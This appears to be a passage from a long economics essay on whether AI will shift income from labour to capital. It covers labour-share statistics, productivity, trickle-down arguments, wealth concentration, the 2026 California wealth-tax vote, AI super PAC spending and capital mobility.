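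The tracker follows this share for electronics and for the industry where it is highest. The electronics share is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share is below its peak from earlier this century. Trammell, who works on the tracker, had found that only about half of spending on electronics goes to capital. The tracker grades both trends neutral, and they are probably the most important results in the table.

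The capital share measures income rather than tasks, so it can stay flat or fall while machines do more of the work. For example, if a parts maker automates half its work and that half becomes almost free, wages make up nearly all of its remaining costs.

Factory productivity doesn't suggest hidden progress. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in American manufacturing has grown by 0.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 2.0% a year since 1987.

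### Growth and productivity in 2026

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to consumer spending and to business investment in AI and software.

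One good quarter is weak evidence, since quarterly growth rates have ranged from 0.1% to 4.3% since the start of 2025. Even if growth stayed at 4.3% a year, the economy would take about 16 years to double, compared with less than four at Nordhaus's threshold.

American productivity has recovered from a slow decade, but it isn't growing unusually fast. Output per hour in business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, but by only 2.4% over the whole year. It has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and an average of 2.2% since 1947.

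The AI boom could be large without adding much to growth yet. Roytburg (2026), in *'I don't think there's a floor'*, reports that US net imports of the large computers used for AI reached an annual rate of $450 billion in 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. Statisticians add an imported server to investment and subtract it as an import, so buying one adds nothing to GDP. It adds to output only when a company uses it to produce something. Ordinary growth during the boom therefore doesn't show that the equipment is useless.

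Some gains from AI may never appear in the statistics. According to *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026), the Nobel laureate Michael Spence thinks the AI transformation may barely register there and still widen wealth inequality. If a free AI model replaces advice that people used to pay for, measured output can fall even though they are better off. This measurement problem is behind Nordhaus's sixth indicator, but it can't hide a true growth explosion, because that would need huge numbers of new machines, power plants and factories.

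### Labour's share of income

American workers received 52.7% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. The share was between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). It fell from 63.9% at the start of 2000 to 53.7% at the start of 2026, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026).

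A second measure, which covers the whole economy, is also at a low. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The share for 2026 as a whole is on course to be below half for the first time since records began in 1929. This measure is lower than the first partly because it leaves out what self-employed people earn from their own work.

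Pay didn't have to fall for this to happen. Hourly compensation rose 0.7% after inflation over the year, while output per hour rose 2.4%.

#### Most of the fall came before AI

The economist Joel Prakken disputes that AI has reduced the labour share. His *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (Haver Analytics, 2026) finds no fall between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026. Prakken calls a falling labour share the surest sign that businesses are adopting AI agents, because agents are near-perfect substitutes for some workers.

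Prakken's figures differ from the official ones because he leaves out taxes such as customs duties, which go to the government rather than to workers or owners. Suppose workers get $55 of a company's $100 output. If a new import duty raises the price to $102 and the government takes the extra $2, the official labour share falls to 53.9%, while Prakken's stays at 55%. By his measure, the labour share fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022 and then stopped falling.

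Prakken is probably right about the years his data cover, but the official share has since dropped another percentage point in six months. Taxes alone could explain that drop only if they had grown by almost 2% of business output in half a year, which seems unlikely.

International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) reports that economists disagree about how much of the earlier fall in the labour share reflects weaker bargaining power, automation and changes in how businesses record income. Changes in recording can lower the measured share without any real change. If the owner of a small law firm starts taking $300,000 as profit instead of salary, the statistics may show a shift from labour to capital.

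Gregory Daco, the chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind record profit margins mostly came from ordinary automation, tighter hiring and capital spending. In Daco's view, AI has so far only increased concentration.

### What AI may have added

Krugman agrees that the labour share was falling well before the boom, but expects AI to make it fall faster. He argues that data centres crowd out other investment, which could lower the labour share even if AI replaced no workers. Suppose $1 billion spent on new houses pays $500 million in wages, and $1 billion spent on a data centre pays $200 million because most of the money buys chips. Moving $300 billion from houses to data centres would then remove $90 billion of wages, or about 0.3% of US output.

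The main question is whether anyone would have built the houses without the AI boom. Borrowing is expensive partly because inflation is high, so some of that investment might not have happened anyway. Roytburg also reports a Chicago manager's view that construction and manufacturing would be in recession without data centres, which suggests that the boom supports some of the jobs Krugman thinks it displaces. The effect Krugman describes would reverse if companies stopped building data centres.

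AI can also move national income towards capital through its suppliers' profits. Nvidia's quarterly profit of $65.3 billion is equivalent to about $261 billion a year, or around 0.8% of US output. Its revenue has doubled in a year. If its profit doubled too, the increase equals about 0.4% of output, and nearly all of it went to shareholders. The comparison is rough because Nvidia earns some of its profit abroad. But a shortage of chips can clearly move national income towards capital, and competition among chipmakers could move it back.

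There are some small signs of AI replacing workers directly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks employment using payroll records from 25,000 American firms. Since ChatGPT's release, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI rather than work alongside it. Among workers of all ages, employment grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% a year in the least exposed.

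The other studies the lab reviewed leave this unsettled. A study from Denmark found the same pattern among young workers, but it was unrelated to whether their employers encouraged AI use, and another study attributes it to remote work. In any case, workers aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4% of the jobs in the lab's sample. If one in ten of those jobs disappeared and none of the workers found other work, the labour share would fall by less than 0.4 percentage points.

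### Who owns the capital

Krugman thinks the usual picture of capitalists against workers is too simple because owners of capital differ widely. When AI profits add $100 to the value of American households' publicly traded shares, $54 goes to the richest 1% and $1 to the poorer half.

The example of the group described earlier, which has 10% of the wages and half of the wealth, illustrates how the fall in the labour share has affected incomes. The group would receive about 24% of all income at the labour share of 2000 and about 29% at today's. It would gain almost 5 points without buying more assets and without any AI system improving itself. This is a real increase in inequality, but it happened over 26 years.

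### A rising capital share with ordinary growth

Growth is ordinary and capital's share of income is rising, as the runaway accumulation thesis predicts, but the same would be true without AI because the trend is 25 years old. The labour share has fallen by about 0.4 percentage points a year since 2000, and at that pace it would take about 125 years to reach zero. It has fallen nearly five times as fast over the past six months, but two quarters are too short a period to tell a new trend from a blip.

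The capital share also can't show whether the same people keep gaining wealth relative to everyone else. None of the tracker's 12 indicators measures who owns the capital, so even if the tracker detected machines taking over production, it could not detect a few families coming to own most of those machines. Better evidence would be a steady rise in the richest households' share of wealth that continued after chip profits and share prices came back down.

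Ordinary growth today is also weak evidence against a later singularity. In the scenario the tracker is meant to detect, machines replace labour so well that capital accumulation drives growth on its own, and the capital share could start to rise well before growth takes off. The claim that runaway accumulation would occur instead of a singularity requires growth to stay ordinary after machines can do most work, and they can't do that yet.

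The supply-chain measure is probably the best one to watch. If AI took over much more work while capital's share of electronics stayed near half, capital owners could keep gaining without explosive growth. If that share began rising towards 100%, explosive growth would become much more likely, and runaway accumulation would be one of its causes.

### What economists expect by 2030

Economists mostly expect AI to improve a lot but the economy to change only a little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with excellent forecasting records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

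On average, the economists gave a 47% chance to moderate progress by 2030, in which AI can do five-day coding tasks and run laboratories with some supervision. They gave a 14% chance to rapid progress, in which AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and robots do nearly all industrial work faster than people. The AI experts gave the two scenarios a combined chance of 62%, compared with the economists' 61%.

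Yet the economists' main forecasts for output, productivity and employment in 2030 stay close to past trends. The economists pointed out that businesses took decades to benefit much from electricity and personal computers, that power plants and data centres take years to build, and that ageing populations and trade wars will slow growth.

Economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario come close to runaway capital accumulation without a singularity. The median economist expects growth of about 3.5% a year, compared with 2.5% in their main forecast, which would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than in the main forecast. The share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050, and AI would cause about half of that fall, or 10 million jobs. The richest tenth of Americans would own 75% of all wealth by 2030 and 80% by 2050. They last owned 80% in 1939,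 and their share fell afterwards, so very high concentration has reversed before.

Economists who imagine very powerful AI mostly expect more concentration and no growth explosion. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 is 1% to 7%, and the top of that range is about a third of Nordhaus's threshold.

The economists may be too cautious. Several said that no rich economy has ever sustained double-digit growth, but that record comes from economies without robots that could do nearly all industrial work. In most of the models that Trammell and Korinek survey, automating production that thoroughly would raise growth by much more than one percentage point. The survey of economists also closed before most of the evidence that AI research sped up in 2026 appeared. If the economists are right, it will be because energy, construction and slow-moving organisations limit what the machines can do.

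## Trickle-down and other claims about who gains

The economists forecast that wealth would become more concentrated after rapid AI progress. Everyone else could end up better or worse off, depending on how much of the extra output reaches them.

Trickle-down is the claim that gains going first to owners reach everyone else through markets, without redistribution. Mostly critics use the term, as in the Common Dreams headline *Study of 50 Years of Tax Cuts For Rich Confirms 'Trickle Down'* (2020). People who want lower taxes on the rich usually call their position supply-side economics.

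Gains from AI could spread in four ways:

1. **Wages.** Machines make workers more productive, or owners spend their profits on things that need human work, and employers pay more.
2. **Prices.** Competition makes goods cheaper or better, so the same pay buys more.
3. **Shares.** Ordinary people own part of the companies that profit.
4. **Taxes and transfers.** The government takes some of the gains and hands them out.

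Gains that reach people through wages, prices or shares count as trickle-down because markets spread them. Government payments don't count, even if the money came from Nvidia's shareholders.

The claim also has a weak version, in which everyone ends up with more than they had before, and a strong version, in which everyone's income grows at roughly the same rate, so the rich don't gain a larger share. Defenders often mean the weak version while critics attack the strong one, and AI could easily make the weak version true and the strong one false.

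### What tax cuts for the rich did

The best-known test of trickle-down is not about AI. Hope and Limberg (2020), in *The economic consequences of major tax cuts for the rich*, studied 18 rich countries over five decades. They built a single measure of how heavily each country taxed the rich, used it to find the years of major cuts, and compared countries that cut taxes with similar countries that didn't. For example, if two countries had been growing at the same pace, and then one cut its top taxes and grew at 2.5% a year while the other grew at 2.4%, the method would attribute a tenth of a percentage point of annual growth to the cut.

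Major tax cuts raised the income share of the rich and had no significant effect on growth or unemployment, according to LSE's *Keeping tax low for rich does not boost economy* (2020). The researchers concluded that governments repairing their budgets after the pandemic needn't worry about the economic consequences of taxing the rich more.

"No significant effect" means researchers can't distinguish the effect from zero, so a small benefit could still exist. But supporters of these cuts promised a benefit big enough to reach everyone, which should have been easier to find.

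The result might not carry over to a fully automated economy, because tax cuts could do more to raise growth there. *Capital in the 22nd Century* argues that if machines can build machines, a lower saving rate means permanently slower growth, which it doesn't today. Leaving more money with people who reinvest it would then raise output, as supply-siders claim, but nearly all the extra output would go to owners of capital rather than workers.

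### Can wages rise while workers' share falls?

The economist David Autor and the researcher B. N. Kausik think that a falling labour share has usually meant rising pay, though it worries people because it sounds like falling pay. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) starts from the fact that the average wage equals output per worker times the labour share. Automation lowers the share and raises output per worker, so the average wage rises if the gain in output per worker outweighs the fall in the share.

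The simplest version of their formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1. Leaving out the term for technology, it is

wage = λ × k^(1 − λ)

where λ is the labour share and k is capital per worker. The table shows what happens when k stays at 20 units and automation pushes the labour share down.

| Labour share | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 33% | 7.4 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 14.8 | 1.5 |
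| 1% | 19.4 | 0.2 |

As the labour share falls, wages rise until it reaches about a third, then fall towards zero. Autor and Kausik prove that the labour share that maximises wages depends only on capital per worker, as long as markets are competitive and doubling all inputs doubles output. They estimate that the labour share is still above this level in all 12 rich countries they studied. In the United States, cutting the labour share by 1% (say, from 60% to 59.4%) would raise the average wage by 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share.

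I would be cautious about these numbers because they seem to depend on the units used to measure capital.

With a labour share of 60% and capital of $200 per hour of work, the simple formula implies that a 1% cut in the share raises wages by about 2.2%. Entering the same capital in thousands of dollars, as 0.2, makes the formula imply that the cut lowers wages by about 2%, although nothing in the economy has changed. Wages can still rise while labour's share falls, but this dependence on units may undermine the claim that today's share is too high.

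Autor and Kausik also acknowledge that if the labour share falls because companies have gained market power, workers lose directly and higher output doesn't make up for it. Fortune (2026) reports that US profit margins hit a record 14.9% of GDP in the second quarter of 2026, while pay after inflation was flat or slightly down. High margins can have other causes, such as the chip shortage, but this pattern doesn't fit the benign account, in which higher output makes up for workers' smaller share.

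Full automation reduces the labour share to the lowest level in the table. Wages can still hold up if capital grows fast enough. At a labour share of 1%, matching the wage that workers earned at 60% takes about 210 units of capital per worker, ten times as many as before. Each further halving of the share requires roughly another doubling of capital. If machines become perfect substitutes for people, even that much capital may not keep wages up, because an employer will never pay a person more than the machine costs.

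#### Where the new jobs would come from

Optimists about wages mostly rely on new work replacing the old. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes how this could happen. When AI makes a service cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that employers need more people for the parts AI can't do. Lower prices in one industry also leave people with more money to spend in others. The report cites a study which found that Finnish firms that bought advanced industrial machines between 1994 and 2018 increased their employment by 23%, because they used the machines to make new products.

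The effect can also go the other way. If a shop replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout machines and one attendant, productivity rises but three people lose their jobs, because self-checkout doesn't make customers buy more groceries. Tawil finds that optimists and pessimists disagree largely about where the savings go next. Optimists expect people to spend them on therapists, restaurants and building work, while pessimists expect companies to spend them on more automation.

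Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr gives some evidence for the optimists in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards or Drive Income and Wealth* (2026). He describes an experiment in which college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses. AI cut the time they needed by 40% and improved the quality of the work by 18%, and those who had done worst without it improved most. This narrows the gap in skill, but employers might either pay the weaker writers more or stop paying extra for the good ones.

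In a Federal Reserve survey, 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with a high school education or less. Barr describes one scenario in which AI narrows inequality and another in which AI widens it, but does not predict which will happen.

Josh Bivens works at the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, but in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending* he sees no evidence yet that AI is displacing many workers or raising the profit share much. He thinks even very bullish forecasts look manageable by historical standards.

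### Cheaper and better products

The best evidence for trickle-down comes from prices. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators captured about 2.2% (range 1.3% to 3.3%) of the value of new technology between 1948 and 2001, and that almost all the rest went to consumers.

Innovators keep so little because they start with a small share, which shrinks as patents expire and rivals copy the idea. Suppose an invention saves the economy $100 a year. On Nordhaus's central estimates, the innovator keeps about $7 in the first year, $2.60 after five years and less than $1 after ten. The share varies by industry. Drug companies seem to keep a substantial part of the value of their products, while farming became much more productive without becoming especially profitable.

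Nordhaus also used the estimate to judge the dot-com boom. Investors had added trillions of dollars to the value of technology companies, which made sense only if those companies could keep most of the value they created. He calculated that if they kept the historical 7%, faster technical progress justified an increase of about $410 billion. The same reasoning gives some grounds for doubting today's AI valuations, though a chipmaker with a 75% gross margin is keeping more than the average innovator.

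#### What people gain from chatbots

AI so far fits the pattern. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked about 2,000 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for a single, randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500 (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026). From the answers, they calculated that the average user would need $124.50, which comes to $172 billion a year across 115 million users.

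AI companies' consumer revenue was only about $14 billion worldwide in 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates the gain to users at $183 billion by July 2026, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

The benefits are spread unevenly among users. The median user would give up chatbots for about $11 a month, or $138 a year. If everyone valued them at the median, the total would be about $16 billion, so most of the $172 billion comes from a minority of heavy users. The $172 billion could be too low, because 12% of people refused even $500 and the calculation caps each person's value at that amount.

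People's answers about hypothetical payments can differ from their real choices, and people who take online surveys probably like computers more than most. Companies also give a lot of AI away while investors cover their losses. If the companies later raise prices, some of the consumers' gain will turn into profit.

One percent of US output is about $325 billion a year. If AI moved that much income from workers to owners, the shift would exceed this estimate of consumers' total gains from chatbots. The comparison leaves out AI's effects on the price and quality of other products, which could eventually matter far more.

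#### Why cheap goods may not be enough

Nordhaus counted only profits above the normal return on an investment, so his 2% is a poor guide to what owners receive. Under full automation, the normal return makes up most of national income.

Suppose a haircut costs $20, with $14 going to the barber and $6 to the owner of the shop. Someone then invents a robot that cuts hair for $2, including a normal return to the robot's owner. If the inventor keeps 2% of the $18 saving, the price falls to $2.36 and customers save $17.64. By Nordhaus's measure, consumers get 98% of the benefit, but owners now receive the whole $2.36 and the barber receives nothing.

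The barber also saves $17.64 on a monthly haircut, but no longer has an income. If the same thing happens in every industry, prices fall by 88% but wages fall to zero, and people without capital can't buy things however cheap they get. Zvi makes this point against the investor Garry Tan, who thinks open markets will do better than redistribution.

#### Would competition be enough?

Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, relies heavily on competition in his argument in *No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality* (Atkinson, 2026). He imagines that AI raises US output from $27 trillion to $100 trillion, and finds absurd the fear that an oligopoly of three or four AI companies would take the extra $73 trillion or so every year. He argues that carmakers, hotels and insurers will still exist and will buy AI from suppliers who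 compete for their business.

This is a good answer to the fear that AI companies will take everything, but it leaves out who owns the carmakers, hotels and insurers. Barr, who also wants strong competition, accepts that competition alone wouldn't reduce inequality.

Atkinson's other arguments are less convincing. He expects people to keep working as plumbers, nurses and kindergarten teachers however capable robots become, but he doesn't explain why robots wouldn't take those jobs. He also thinks automating lawyers, consultants and psychiatrists would reduce inequality, because ordinary people would pay less for their services and fewer people would earn high salaries. This could well happen with therapy or simple legal advice. But big companies and rich people buy much of the most expensive legal and consulting work, so they would get much of the saving.

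Atkinson thinks inequality is mostly about a few winners, such as the hedge fund manager who earns $500 million. That may describe salaries today, but a hedge fund manager takes a cut of the returns on other people's capital and would earn more if AI raised those returns.

### Owning a piece of the machines

If income shifts from wages to machines, people could live on the income from owning machines. IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world* argues that workers can gain from automation by owning part of the robots that replace them. Autor and Kausik hope that people whose wages rise will invest some of the money, but they warn of political trouble if workers own little capital.

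According to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, 42% of Americans held no shares in 2022, either directly or through funds, and about a quarter had no wealth or were in debt.

Some recent figures look better for the poorer half. Pringle (2026), in *Get used to the K-shaped economy*, gives Federal Reserve data on how American wealth has changed since 2010:

| | 2010 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest 50% | $0.33 trillion | $4.25 trillion | 13 times as much |
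| Richest 0.1% | $6.53 trillion | $24.89 trillion | 3.8 times as much |
| Gap | $6.2 trillion | $20.6 trillion | 3.3 times as much |

The poorer half's wealth grew much faster in percentage terms, so both the weak and strong versions of trickle-down hold here. But starting in 2010 makes that growth look larger, because the housing crash had just wiped out much of what poorer families owned. A recovery in house prices also doesn't give those families a share in the profits of AI.

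So far, the gains from the AI boom have gone mainly to people who own shares. Pringle reports that the consultancy Oxford Economics estimates AI has raised American household wealth by more than 7%, mostly for people with high incomes. The firm's chief executive, Innes McFee, thinks AI could eventually narrow the gap between rich and poor by making low-paid workers more productive, but probably not within ten years.

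The economist Dean Baker thinks the boom hurts most people. He cites a Moody's analysis which found that all the growth in real spending over one recent year came from the richest fifth. Wilkins, in *Tech CEOs Say AI Is Ushering in an Age of Abundance*, reports that Baker also compares workers' pay with consumer spending. Before the pandemic, pay equaled 75% to 76% of consumer spending, and by late 2025 it was below 72%. Baker estimates that the difference amounts to about $1 trillion a year in spending that depends on things like high share prices rather than on pay.

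He expects a recession if the bubble bursts, but thinks most people would end up better off. That seems optimistic to me unless the government quickly replaces the lost spending, since low-paid workers usually lose their jobs first in a recession.

 Without that help, a crash could leave them worse off for years.

Under full automation, people who already owned shares would do very well. A household that wants $40,000 a year needs $800,000 if capital earns 5%, but only $200,000 if it earns 20%. An investment of $10,000 in an index fund earning 15% grows to about $164,000 in twenty years. But someone who starts with nothing and can't earn a wage still has nothing, whatever the return. This route therefore depends on people buying shares before their wages disappear, or on somebody giving them shares afterwards, which is no longer trickle-down if the government does it.

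### Promises of abundance

Wilkins reports that technology executives often promise AI will bring abundance to everyone, including the poorest. Tawil quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who thinks AI may cause "the most dramatic and sustained economic boom of all time", with record growth in jobs and wages. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

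Ben Thompson makes a thoughtful version of the abundance argument in *AI and the Human Condition*, a reply to Trammell and Patel in his technology newsletter, Stratechery. He argues that if AI can do everything, then everyone can have everything, and it hardly matters who owns the robots. He also finds it odd to imagine AI that capable while assuming that people still control it under the property laws of 2025. He would expect ideas about property to change a lot on the way to that much abundance.

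The argument is weakest in moving from "AI can do everything" to "everyone can have everything." Robots able to feed everyone will feed only the people their owners choose. The world could already feed many people who go hungry. Thompson's remark about property fills the gap, because people would get their share if society changed the rules of ownership. But then the gains would spread through politics, which is what Trammell and Patel call for.

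Thompson's other argument is about work. In 1810, 81% of Americans worked in agriculture, and two hundred years later about 1% did. Machines replaced farm workers, food became much cheaper, and people moved to jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined (his example is podcasting). He expects people to keep wanting things made by other people, and expects good AI art to make human art more valuable.

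He fairly objects that anyone who thinks people will still envy the rich in a world of plenty is assuming that human nature persists, and should therefore accept that people will still want human company, art and attention. But an economy built on human appeal might pay a few people extremely well and most people very little, as in podcasting, where one person can entertain millions. Nursing and teaching spread income more widely because one person can look after only so many others.

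### Everyone richer, and one family far ahead

Abundance would address some objections to concentration but not others. Suppose a country has 100 households. The richest earns $2 million a year, almost all from capital, and the other 99 earn $80,000 each. The rich household's income grows at 15% a year and everyone else's at 3%, both adjusted for the prices of ordinary goods.

| Year | Richest household | Each other household | Richest household's share |
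|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 million | $80,000 | 20% |
| 10 | $8.1 million | $108,000 | 43% |
| 25 | $66 million | $168,000 | 80% |
| 50 | $2.2 billion | $351,000 | 98% |

Everybody gets richer every year, and faster than most Americans have recently, but the top share still approaches 100%. The economy as a whole never grows faster than 15% a year, which is below Nordhaus's 20% threshold for an economic singularity, so this is runaway accumulation without a singularity.

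Poverty is no longer a good objection in this country, but it would be again if the 3% turned out to be wrong. The wage, price and share routes have to justify that number, because the example doesn't.

Whether envy matters depends on what one values. Thompson believes that people judge their lives by comparison, so wider access to luxuries can leave them feeling worse off. Zvi would take a thousand times his present wealth and a life without ageing even if somebody else owned a galaxy. He points to a recent review in *Nature*, which concluded that economic inequality doesn't equate to poor well-being or mental health. But the studies it reviewed cover ordinary societies, none of which had one household with 98% of the income.

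Some things, such as well-located land, can't become abundant. Suppose every household spends a fifth of its income on a fixed supply of land. The other 99 households can afford 80% of the land at the start and less than 2% after fifty years, so each ends up with about a fiftieth of the land it began with. If living standards depend four fifths on goods and one fifth on land, these households are only about 50% better off after fifty years, even though their incomes have more than quadrupled.

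The squeeze would be milder if the rich household reinvested most of its income, or wanted different land from everyone else. Trammell and Patel imagine quadrillionaires competing for the most beautiful beaches and ignoring the family homes around Kansas City.

In the example, helping everyone else also becomes cheap for the rich household. In the first year, doubling the income of the other 99 households would cost almost four times what the rich household earns. After fifty years, it would cost 1.6% of the rich household's income. Trickle-down could help the others even without a tax. If the rich household spent 1% of its income on human teachers, musicians and cooks, that would be about $219,000 for each of the other households. But it wouldn't need to spend this money and could stop at any time.

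The objection Zvi takes most seriously is about power, and growth makes the problem worse. If each household spends 1% of its income on politics, the 99 together outspend the richest household by four to one at the start. Fifty years later, each of the 99 is more than four times as rich, but the richest household outspends them combined by 62 to one.

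## Political power, property rights and redistribution

A household that outspends all its neighbours on politics by 62 to one can still be outvoted. For wealth to keep concentrating, the people without it must also lose their ability to win some of it back through voting, taxes or bargaining.

### How concentrated wealth could protect itself

The more familiar worry is that rich people buy political power. The investor Paul Graham used to say that technology billionaires didn't influence elections, pay for pardons or buy up news media. In a remark that Zvi quotes, Graham concedes that all three have now happened, although he says most technology billionaires still just want to work on their gadgets.

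A deeper worry is that governments would stop needing most people. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have linked the spread of democracy to industrialisation, which gave economic power to a mass of workers who could easily organise. *Capital in the 22nd Century* describes the fear that once machines do the work, workers will have no labour to withhold and will lose their political power. Astral Codex Ten adds that countries competing to have strong economies needed educated people who were free to move and start businesses, and that these people eventually demanded the vote and then a share of the income. Cheap AI labour would remove that pressure, though established democracies might continue for a while without it.

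Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named this problem in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays, by analogy with the oil states that Butterick also discusses. A government that can fund itself with revenue from AI has little financial reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy or content.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control of their institutions without any AI seizing power. One of its authors, commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay, lists what keeps a state under human control: people do its thinking, people staff its army and police, citizens could revolt, and citizens vote. The commenter thinks automation weakens all four at about the same time as it lowers the labour share. Elections might still take place, but if the government ignored the result, nobody could strike, mutiny or refuse an order.

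But governments also share with people whose work they don't need. Retired people produce little, yet Social Security and Medicare have more political protection than other American benefits. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) attribute this to the common view that retired people earned these benefits by working. A generation that had never worked couldn't make the same claim, so the example is only partly reassuring.

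### Money and votes in 2026

In November 2026, California voters rejected Proposition 40, which would have charged billionaires a one-time tax of 5% on most of their wealth, including their stakes in companies (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one, according to Hwang (2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*).

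The $378 million was a cheap investment for the billionaires, since one person worth $10 billion could have owed up to $500 million in tax. They also put a counter-measure, Proposition 42, on the ballot, and it passed. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) calls it a new obstacle to future wealth taxes.

The result doesn't prove that money decided the vote. The tax divided Democrats, and opponents warned that rich people would leave the state. Zvi thinks some redistribution will be essential if human labour loses its value, but he had called the proposal supremely stupid because it would tax founders on start-up shares they can't easily sell. On the same ballot, voters approved a tax on high incomes, according to LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026).

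Most AI fortunes consist of unsold shares, which income tax largely misses. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that California's billionaires paid individual income tax equal to 0.2% of their wealth a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, the rejected tax would have equalled 25 years of their income tax.

The AI industry's political spending had mixed results. Much of it went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs backed by OpenAI and the venture capital firm a16z wanted to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who pushed them. The largest network, Leading the Future, and its rival, Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to figures from The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future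 AI Super PAC* (2026). Of this, $21.3 million was spent supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature. Bores lost, though he thinks the spending drew attention to AI as an issue.

By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes them changing tactics as they faced a bipartisan backlash. Most of the Republicans they backed in November lost, including their biggest general-election bet (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Some of those candidates might have lost anyway, since it was a good year for progressives.

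Money seems to have worked better at blocking one measure than at helping an unpopular industry choose lawmakers. But American workers still receive about half of national income, so these elections can't show what would happen once they no longer do. The very rich also don't all want the same thing. Dario Amodei, whose company is among the largest beneficiaries of the boom, has told billionaires to support a well-designed progressive tax, warning that they will otherwise get a bad one "designed by a mob".

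### Redistribution may get easier at home

Trammell and Patel expect the shift from labour to capital to make redistribution easier, as long as democracy lasts. Governments hesitate to tax high earners heavily today because people might work less or start fewer companies, but robots don't need an incentive to work. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages, so a government could take more of it without threatening personal rights in general.

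Saving would still respond to taxes, and under full automation saving drives growth. Existing taxes would also collect a smaller share of AI's gains if those gains went to capital. Dynan and colleagues compare two scenarios over 30 years in which the richest fifth of Americans receive all the extra income from AI. In one, AI raises yearly productivity growth by half a percentage point, and the extra income is a mixture of wages and returns on capital. In the other, AI raises productivity growth by a full point, and all the extra income is returns on capital. Federal debt ends up lower by 49% of GDP in both. The second economy has twice the extra growth, but the government collects only about 15% of the new capital income, compared with about 26% of the richest fifth's income today.

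New laws could change that. In the United States, recent expansions of health insurance and tax credits reduced inequality, while the tax cuts of 2017 and 2025 increased it.

Trammell and Patel think people might keep some power through their ability to cause damage, even if they can't stop production. For example, advanced AI could let a disgruntled worker engineer a virus. Trammell and Patel hope societies can find a much milder form of this leverage that still gives everyone a say. The *Gradual Disempowerment* commenter finds this unconvincing because a virus threatens people more than it threatens a state that runs on machines, and a state that feared its citizens would have a reason to watch and confine them. The commenter seems right, and the threat of mass murder would be a worse basis for the right to vote than being needed.

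### Capital can leave

Borders make redistribution harder because people care much more about where they live than where their investments are. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax on capital. If the investor puts all new investment in the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about eight years at a 5% annual return, two years at 20%, or seven months at 100%.

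Factories that don't need skilled workers could operate almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or space. A small tax haven can't become a great power today because it has few workers, but with robots it could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. In 2010 the United States broke Swiss banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to foreign banks that didn't report their American customers. The threat worked because the American economy was so much larger than Switzerland's.

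Zvi is less worried about a tax on this scale, at least while wealth stays on Earth, because major powers can restrict capital movements and put pressure on weaker countries. Current ownership supports this view, since five American companies held most of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and the US government could tax them by itself. The government would have less time to act if returns rose.

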